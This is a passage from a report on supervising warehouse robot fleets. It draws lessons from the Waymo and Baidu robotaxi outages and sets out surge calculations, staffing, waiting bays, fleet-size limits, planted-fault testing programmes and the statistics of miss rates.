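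These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but the available accounts do not include a later outage of similar size that tested them. The regional marking would also help little in a surge with a different cause, such as a faulty map update.

### The Wuhan failure

Robots can send a surge of requests only if they can still reach someone. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across the city of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, Reuters (2026) reported. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their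 hazard lights flashing.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The passenger's calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of heavy traffic alongside. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped robotaxis.

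Little is known for certain about the cause. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A commentary on the Chinese site iFeng (2026) states as fact that the cars lost their cloud link and stopped where they were, but it cites no official finding. According to FintecDaily (2026), Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies by 5 September.

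China responded to the outage by suspending new licences for driverless vehicles in April, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The authorities halted Baidu's service in Wuhan, but existing services elsewhere continued. Some cities gradually resumed issuing permits after a national safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Residents of some outlying districts of Wuhan could order Baidu's cars again from August.

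China has since published its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the iFeng commentary, the final draft required a car to respond reasonably using its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

### What carries over to warehouses

If Zhu is right about Wuhan, the two failures call for different preparations. More remote assistants, or fewer questions from the cars, would have helped in San Francisco. In Wuhan, more assistants would not have helped because they could not have reached the cars, so the outcome depended on what each car did alone.

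Both kinds of failure can occur in a warehouse, because its robots also share software, maps, radio channels and floor space. One bad update can cause 60 robots to flag the same junction as uncertain. A failed server can cut off communication with all of them, and the EU's Machinery Regulation may then require every robot to stop.

A warehouse has advantages over a city. It can keep the public out, its robots carry no passengers, and a technician can walk to most of them within minutes. The operator can halt all work without asking anyone. But an aisle may be only one robot wide, so a stopped robot can block everything behind it, whereas a car can often drive around a stopped robotaxi. Neither robotaxi failure shows how a fleet that reassigns its own work behaves when many robots need help at once.

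### Detecting a shared cause and answering once

Software can recognise a surge sooner by counting requests of each kind separately. Suppose normal exceptions in the example warehouse fall evenly into ten kinds, each occurring three times an hour. If the software raises an alert when three of one kind arrive within the same five-minute block, it will raise about two false alerts a shift by chance. In the wet-floor surge, with an extra request every minute, the alert would come after three to five minutes. A count of all kinds together would need a higher limit and usually more time, because five minutes normally bring two or three exceptions in total, compared with seven or eight in the surge.

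The site should decide in advance how to respond to the alert when a given number of robots are waiting. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to climb. If the example surge lasted that long, about 25 of the 60 robots would be waiting, even with the same allowance for stopped robots. When ten robots are waiting, for example, the fleet could stop sending others into the affected zone without human approval.

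Next, the supervisor needs a way to answer all the robots together. The 20 extra requests in the surge would take the supervisor 30 minutes to handle one by one. A single instruction could replace most of that work: "Wet floor at crossing 3: cross at walking pace and do not ask, until 10:40." It should reach the robots that have not yet asked as well as those already waiting. In a decentralised fleet some robots may miss it, but they will stop and ask as before.

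The supervisor should first try the instruction on one robot and watch it cross. The robots should then leave in small groups, because seventeen starting at once would meet at the same crossing and could jam it again. Waymo returned its cars to their depots in waves. No shared instruction should override a robot's own detection of people.

### Reserve staff

A second person makes a large difference even if they arrive late. Two people can clear 80 exceptions an hour, so after the surge they reduce the backlog by 50 an hour, compared with 10 for one person.

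| When the second person starts | Most robots waiting | Time to clear the backlog after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 100 minutes |
| 30 minutes after the surge ends | 17 | 44 minutes |
| As the surge ends | 17 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes into the surge | 10 | 12 minutes |

This reserve can be someone with other duties, such as a shift leader or a packer, provided they have a login, a second screen and regular practice. Technicians are a poor choice because they will probably be needed on the floor during the same event. The two people also need to divide the robots by area or by cause, so that they do not free two robots into each other's path.

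Someone other than the supervisor should answer the emergency telephone. Waymo's hotline became hard to reach during the same event that made first responders need it. A warehouse has the same weakness if a technician in aisle 12 has to call a supervisor who is working through 17 requests.

Extra people at desks cannot help when the network is down. If all 60 robots stop and each needs a 90-second check on the floor before it restarts, one person needs 90 minutes, plus the time to walk between them. Shanghai now requires companies that test or demonstrate driverless cars to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. A warehouse can set a similar limit for robots that block an exit or a main aisle, and have enough technicians to meet it.

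### Clearing the way before waiting

Zhu argued that the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over to the roadside. Warehouse robots can pull aside in the same way if the site has places for them to wait. In the calculated surge, 17 robots are left waiting, so the floor needs at least 17 waiting places, spread out so that robots have only a short drive to reach one, and none should block a door or a fire exit.

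The robots must be able to use these places without outside help. While the radio works, neighbouring robots can message each other to agree on which takes which place. When it fails, they need a fixed rule, such as driving to the next marked bay on the right and stopping behind any robot already there. Robots near the front of a line should move first, or those behind will have nowhere to go.

Some robots should stay where they are, because one that has lost its position could drive into a rack and one with an unstable load could drop it. It is also unclear whether the Machinery Regulation allows a robot to drive even a few metres after its supervisory function fails. The buyer should get the manufacturer's answer in writing before deciding where to put the bays.

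### Limiting the size of the fleet

A supervisor assigned as many robots as one person can handle on an average day will have too many on a bad day. The table repeats the surge calculation for different fleets, each with one supervisor and the same tripling of exceptions for 20 minutes.

| Robots | Normal utilisation | Waiting when the surge ends | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 7 | 20 minutes |
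| 50 | 63% | 12 | 47 minutes |
| 56 | 70% | 15 | 73 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 17 | 100 minutes |
| 70 | 88% | 22 | 4 hours 20 minutes |

Going from 60 robots to 70 adds only five to the backlog but more than doubles the recovery time, because the supervisor has little spare capacity left. A site can base its fleet limit on the number of robots that can wait safely. With ten waiting places, one supervisor and this surge, the limit is 46 robots, compared with 56 under the 70 per cent utilisation rule.

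Chinese cities have begun to set such limits by law. Shanghai's rules for testing and demonstration, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per car by default and allow up to three cars per officer with approval. At three to one, the example warehouse would need 20 supervisors. Warehouse robots are slower and work away from the public, so a site could hardly justify that cost. A fixed ratio also doesn't account for how many robots can fail together. SFMTA asked California's regulators for something more flexible, emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies update whenever they add vehicles or territory.

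The limit can also change during the day. If the reserve supervisor goes home at six, the site can park 14 of its 60 robots until a replacement supervisor arrives. It can also park some robots before a software update or when a storm threatens the power supply, while there is still time to send them to their bays in an orderly way.

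## Testing whether the supervision works

A fleet limit based on queue formulas assumes that the supervisor notices each problem and gives a command that solves it. To check this, a site has to cause problems on purpose, because nobody can count the faults that everyone missed in ordinary work.

### A test programme in four stages

Testing can begin in simulation, before the robots arrive. Supervisors use the real screens while software imitates the fleet, so the site can safely rehearse a person walking into a closed aisle or a failure of all 60 robots. The site can also test several supervisors on the same fault. But a simulator includes only the problems its designers thought of, and it may deliver every message on time even though the building's radio does not.

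The second stage uses planted faults on the real floor before the warehouse takes customers' orders. These trials test whether commands reach the robots as well as how the supervisor responds. Closing aisle 12 within a minute achieves little if four robots behind steel racking never receive the command. Someone on the floor should know the plan for each trial and have the safety-rated stop button within reach.

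Once a site is open, unannounced drills test whether staff notice faults they don't expect. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when, and should treat every alarm as real. A drill must never put anyone in the path of a moving robot, and a second person must be ready to end it if a real problem arises. Some drills should run during the busiest hour and others at the end of the night shift, because a supervisor who passes on a quiet morning may fail at those times.

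The last stage is to review each incident using the robots' logs and a recording of the supervisor's screen. Warning signs look obvious to a reviewer who knows how the incident ended. To reduce this bias, reviewers can show the recording to other supervisors, stop it before the outcome and ask what they would do. Reviewing a few shifts chosen at random may also uncover faults that caused no incident.

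A basic set of planted faults for the example warehouse could look like this:

| Type of fault | How to plant it | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Raises an exception | Put an empty carton in front of robot 23's pick-up point | Answer the request and send a technician |
| Raises no exception | Stack cartons across the entrance to aisle 12, so that robots turn back and take other orders | Notice that nothing is coming out of the aisle, and close it |
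| Hidden by reassignment | Halve robot B's top speed, so that other robots win its orders | Find the slowdown in the records and withdraw B |
| Lost link | Switch off robot 30's radio in an aisle with nobody in it | Assume the robot may still be moving, and close the aisle |
| Surge | In simulation, add 20 requests about one crossing within 20 minutes | Recognise the shared cause and answer with one instruction |

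Each fault needs its own deadline. Ten minutes might be the limit for the blocked aisle, while a whole shift would be reasonable for robot B, whose slow wheel adds only seconds to each trip.

### Five measures and how they mislead

Time to notice runs from the start of the fault to the supervisor's first sign of awareness, such as selecting the robot. The average leaves out any fault that nobody noticed. If a supervisor notices four faults after one, two, two and three minutes and misses a fifth, the average is still two minutes. The site should therefore report the number of misses beside the average.

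Time to an effective command should be measured until the robots have obeyed and the problem has stopped growing. A fast answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash. A site that measured only response times would have counted the request as resolved.

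Early in 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other self-driving vehicle companies, including Waymo, answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Waymo wrote that its software can reject a remote assistant's suggestion and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, says the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances. A warehouse can test whether its own robots reject bad instructions by having a supervisor give a wrong answer in a trial.

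The share of faults that supervisors notice without an alert shows whether anyone is watching the robots that haven't triggered one. However, better alerts can make this share fall. If the software reports an idle aisle after 10 minutes and the supervisor would have spotted it after 12, the fault isn't counted as noticed without an alert. The site can switch off some alerts in simulation to see what supervisors notice by themselves.

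To calculate the share of interventions that helped, a site's managers need to know what would have happened without them. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, so counting every request that ends well would credit people with the cars' own work. In simulation, a site can run the same fault with and without the supervisor's command. The comparison may show that the robots do better alone, as in simulations by Bolarinwa and colleagues, where human intervention lengthened the work. A high share can also mean that the supervisor intervenes too rarely. A supervisor who helps in nine of ten interventions scores 90 per cent but solves far fewer problems than one who helps in 40 of 60 and scores 67 per cent.

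The number of interventions is even harder to interpret. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, argued that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead, and Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial. They are right that the count alone is a poor measure of how much work people do, but they could publish it with a definition of what they counted and the average handling time.

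The override rate, the share of proposed plans that a supervisor changes, may be low because the plans are good or because nobody reads them. A site can distinguish between these explanations by planting flawed plans in a simulation. Suppose two supervisors each change 2 per cent of plans in normal work, but when given 20 flawed plans in a simulation, one rejects 18 and the other rejects three. This suggests that the first supervisor changes few plans in normal work because most are good, while the second does not check them closely.

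### Pausing a simulation to test awareness

Supervisors can answer every request correctly and still have a poor idea of what the fleet is doing. To measure their situation awareness, a site can pause a simulation, hide the display and ask them questions, as *FleetScape* did with drone pilots. The pauses should be unpredictable, and the site can check the answers against the simulator's record of each moment.

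For the example warehouse, the questions might be:

- Which aisles are closed, and which robots have stopped reporting?
- Why has nothing come out of aisle 12 for ten minutes?
- Which lorry will leave without some of its orders if nothing changes?

The questions should cover facts that would change the supervisor's decisions. Wong and Seet cite a rescue-robot competition in which an operator did not know that the robot's camera was pointing off-centre. The mistake wasted more than half the team's running time, and asking the operator where the camera was pointing would have exposed it.

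The method has three weaknesses. After the first pause, supervisors may start memorising whatever they were asked about. Hiding the display also tests memory, so a supervisor who can find any fact on the screen in two seconds may still score badly. Finally, the display should not be hidden from someone supervising a live fleet, so the test has to be run in a simulation, and a good score there may not carry over to real operations.

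### What 60 caught faults prove

Suppose supervisors catch all 60 faults in a trial. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, because people who miss one fault in 50 will often catch 60 in a row. The highest miss rate that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − miss rate)^60 = 0.05

miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, or about 5 per cent

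Dividing three by the number of faults gives nearly the same answer. If the real fleet develops ten faults of these kinds each week, a 5 per cent miss rate means supervisors miss one every two weeks.

| Faults planted, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the 60 faults consist of 12 of each type, the first row applies to each type separately. A trial with no misses then supports a limit of 5 per cent on the miss rate for that mixture, but a limit of 22 per cent for lost links or any other single type. One miss among the 60 raises the overall limit to nearly 8 per cent, and the site would need 93 faults with only one miss to bring it back to 5.

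The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the faults that will occur later. Testing the same two people 60 times gives little evidence of how a third supervisor would perform, and if every test uses a stack of cartons, nobody learns how supervisors would handle a frozen camera. At one drill a week, collecting 60 results takes about 14 months, and by then a software update may have changed the screen that the first drills tested.

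### Safety methods for swarms

Results like these can form part of a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a way to build one for a swarm. They point out that existing robot standards cover individual machines but not the behaviour that arises when many interact.

The process has six stages. Developers first define the swarm's task, surroundings and hazards, then turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements. Next they decide what data and test conditions they need, then design the rules each robot follows. They check the swarm against the requirements, and finally install it and test it in realistic conditions. If they find a problem at any stage, they may return to an earlier one.

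*AERoS* uses the example of a cloakroom where robots store and fetch visitors' jackets. Some requirements apply to the swarm as a whole. For example, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds at any time. Other requirements cover deliberately introduced faults. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, for instance, the number standing still must not rise by 10 per cent or more.

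One trained supervisor must monitor 5 to 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may request that person's help at once. The example warehouse, with 60 robots and one supervisor, meets neither requirement. Under the earlier queue assumptions, five or more robots would be waiting for help or receiving it about 24 per cent of the time. A second supervisor would cut that to about 1 per cent, but each would still monitor 30 robots, which exceeds the limit of 20.

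A warehouse should treat these numbers as examples. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked nearly all of them in a simulation of a laboratory four metres square, but neither step shows how many robots a person can monitor. Abeywickrama and colleagues say the process still needs a complete worked example.

In a follow-up, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the cloakroom more thoroughly by checking whether five robots would stay out of a zone in front of a fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used model checking, in which software examines every path through a simplified mathematical model.

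The robots broke the rule under every method. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds per trial in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in the physical trials. Five trials are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a site that relied on the simulation would have underestimated the problem. The agreement between model checking and simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built the mathematical model from simulation data.

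The robots moved partly at random, and the tape marking the zone had no effect on them. The researchers suggest adding a radio beacon that robots can detect, then repeating all the tests. Their cameras lost track of one robot for almost 23 seconds. A warehouse that judges its drills from position records needs to check for such gaps, or it may pass a robot that entered a closed aisle while it wasn't being tracked.

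*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) offers a shorter method, with ten questions for engineers to answer before using a swarm in the real world. The first four are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether people can analyse failures, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and hacking, with one question on each for the single robot and one for the swarm. Covering both is useful because 60 robots can each pass every individual test and still block an exit together.

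Hunt and Hauert briefly apply the checklist to warehouses and suggest that the supervisory system could keep a short-term recording of the whole floor, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They call the checklist preliminary, and its questions have no pass marks, so a supplier could answer the one about preventing unwanted behaviour by pointing to a stop button. Results from planted faults would be a much better answer for the buyer.

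### Trials outside the laboratory

Few researchers test swarms outside controlled settings. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reviewed 330 papers on swarm and multi-robot methods and found that 8 per cent included outdoor experiments and only 1 per cent tested more than three drones outdoors.

One trial used up to eight drones. Researchers on the ground deliberately sent a wrong command that ordered every drone to the same point. Twice a second, each drone calculated the space it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the result. A drone braked and hovered if its space overlapped with another's. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, an average of 3.2 seconds before impact.

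They did so even though about 40 per cent of the messages never arrived, a loss the researchers' simulator had not reproduced. The design allows for lost messages by giving each drone several chances to receive a warning. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost and the losses are independent, at least one of five gets through 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4^5). By the same method as for the 60 planted faults, 140 successes are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2 per cent. The rate could be higher because drones that flew together shared the same weather and radio conditions.

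Phillips and colleagues tested the software but did not measure whether a person would have noticed the bad command. Based on their trial, a warehouse could plant a sixth fault, a mistaken instruction from the supervisor that the robots should refuse.

Warehouse swarm trials can be very small. *Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags* (2026) describes one with three robots and seven carriers in an arena 3.75 metres square. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the move from benchmark environments to industrial use as an open problem in its case study of an industrial robotics competition. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for test results from a working site similar in size to its own, and still test the supervision by deliberately introducing faults on its own floor.

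### What weakens a supervisor who passed

A supervisor who does well in a one-hour trial may do worse after months of quiet shifts. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours. Decentralised software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

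Participants were distracted for almost half the time. Over the four hours, they became less able to keep their attention on the task, yet they generally reacted faster to events from the system. Fast responses to prompts are therefore poor evidence that someone is watching. Even so, four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second best seemed to cope by regularly switching attention back to the vehicles.

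The example supervisor, who handles an exception every two minutes, is unlikely to get bored. If better robots cut the rate from 30 an hour to three, requests would arrive every 20 minutes, as in the middle version of the experiment. The site could then add robots or give the supervisor other work that is easy to interrupt. To find out whether sound alerts help its own staff, the site could copy the design of Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in which each participant worked two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without.

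Supervisors also get less practice as robots improve. If a site has six supervisors and one robot a month needs difficult remote driving, each supervisor does it about twice a year. The kind of help robots need changes too. Motional, a robotaxi company, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent now. A supervisor trained on the 2022 mix would have practised mostly for problems that are now uncommon.

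Initial training at these companies moves from safe settings to live ones. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom work, a closed course and supervised practice. May Mobility's staff must pass tests in simulation before they assist real vehicles, first on private roads and then on public ones. May Mobility also turns poorly handled requests into simulations for later training. A warehouse could also build simulations from its incidents and failed drills, and have every supervisor repeat the rare cases a few times a year.

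Shift lengths and breaks vary by company. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, assigns its remote staff to 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from the desk. Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as lunch. The letters describing these rules don't give error rates, so they don't show which arrangement works best.

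A single warehouse would struggle to test whether its supervisors catch fewer faults late in a shift. It would need about 140 drills early in the shift and another 140 late in it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 85 per cent of faults caught. It makes more sense to schedule regular breaks from the start. The breaks need cover, because about five exceptions arrive in the example warehouse during a ten-minute break.

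Output targets can undo good training by penalizing supervisors who order a stop. Closing aisle 12 for ten minutes delays about eight orders. If the supervisor's bonus depends on orders per hour, every closure counts against them, and they get no credit for preventing an injury. Motional measures staff performance partly by how long they take to connect and resolve a request, which could tempt them to answer before they have looked properly. It also measures whether they complete the request successfully. At Tesla, experienced staff check a random sample of cases for correct decisions.

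Aurora says it does not retaliate against employees who report fatigue or safety concerns. A warehouse could give similar protection to supervisors who stop robots by closing an aisle as a precaution. It would leave those closures out of the supervisors' output figures and judge each one by what the screen showed at the time. It should expect some closures to prove unnecessary, because a supervisor who never closes an aisle needlessly is probably waiting too long. To test whether the protection works, the site can stage the same blockage on a quiet morning and in the hour before the lorries leave, and compare how long supervisors take to close the aisle.
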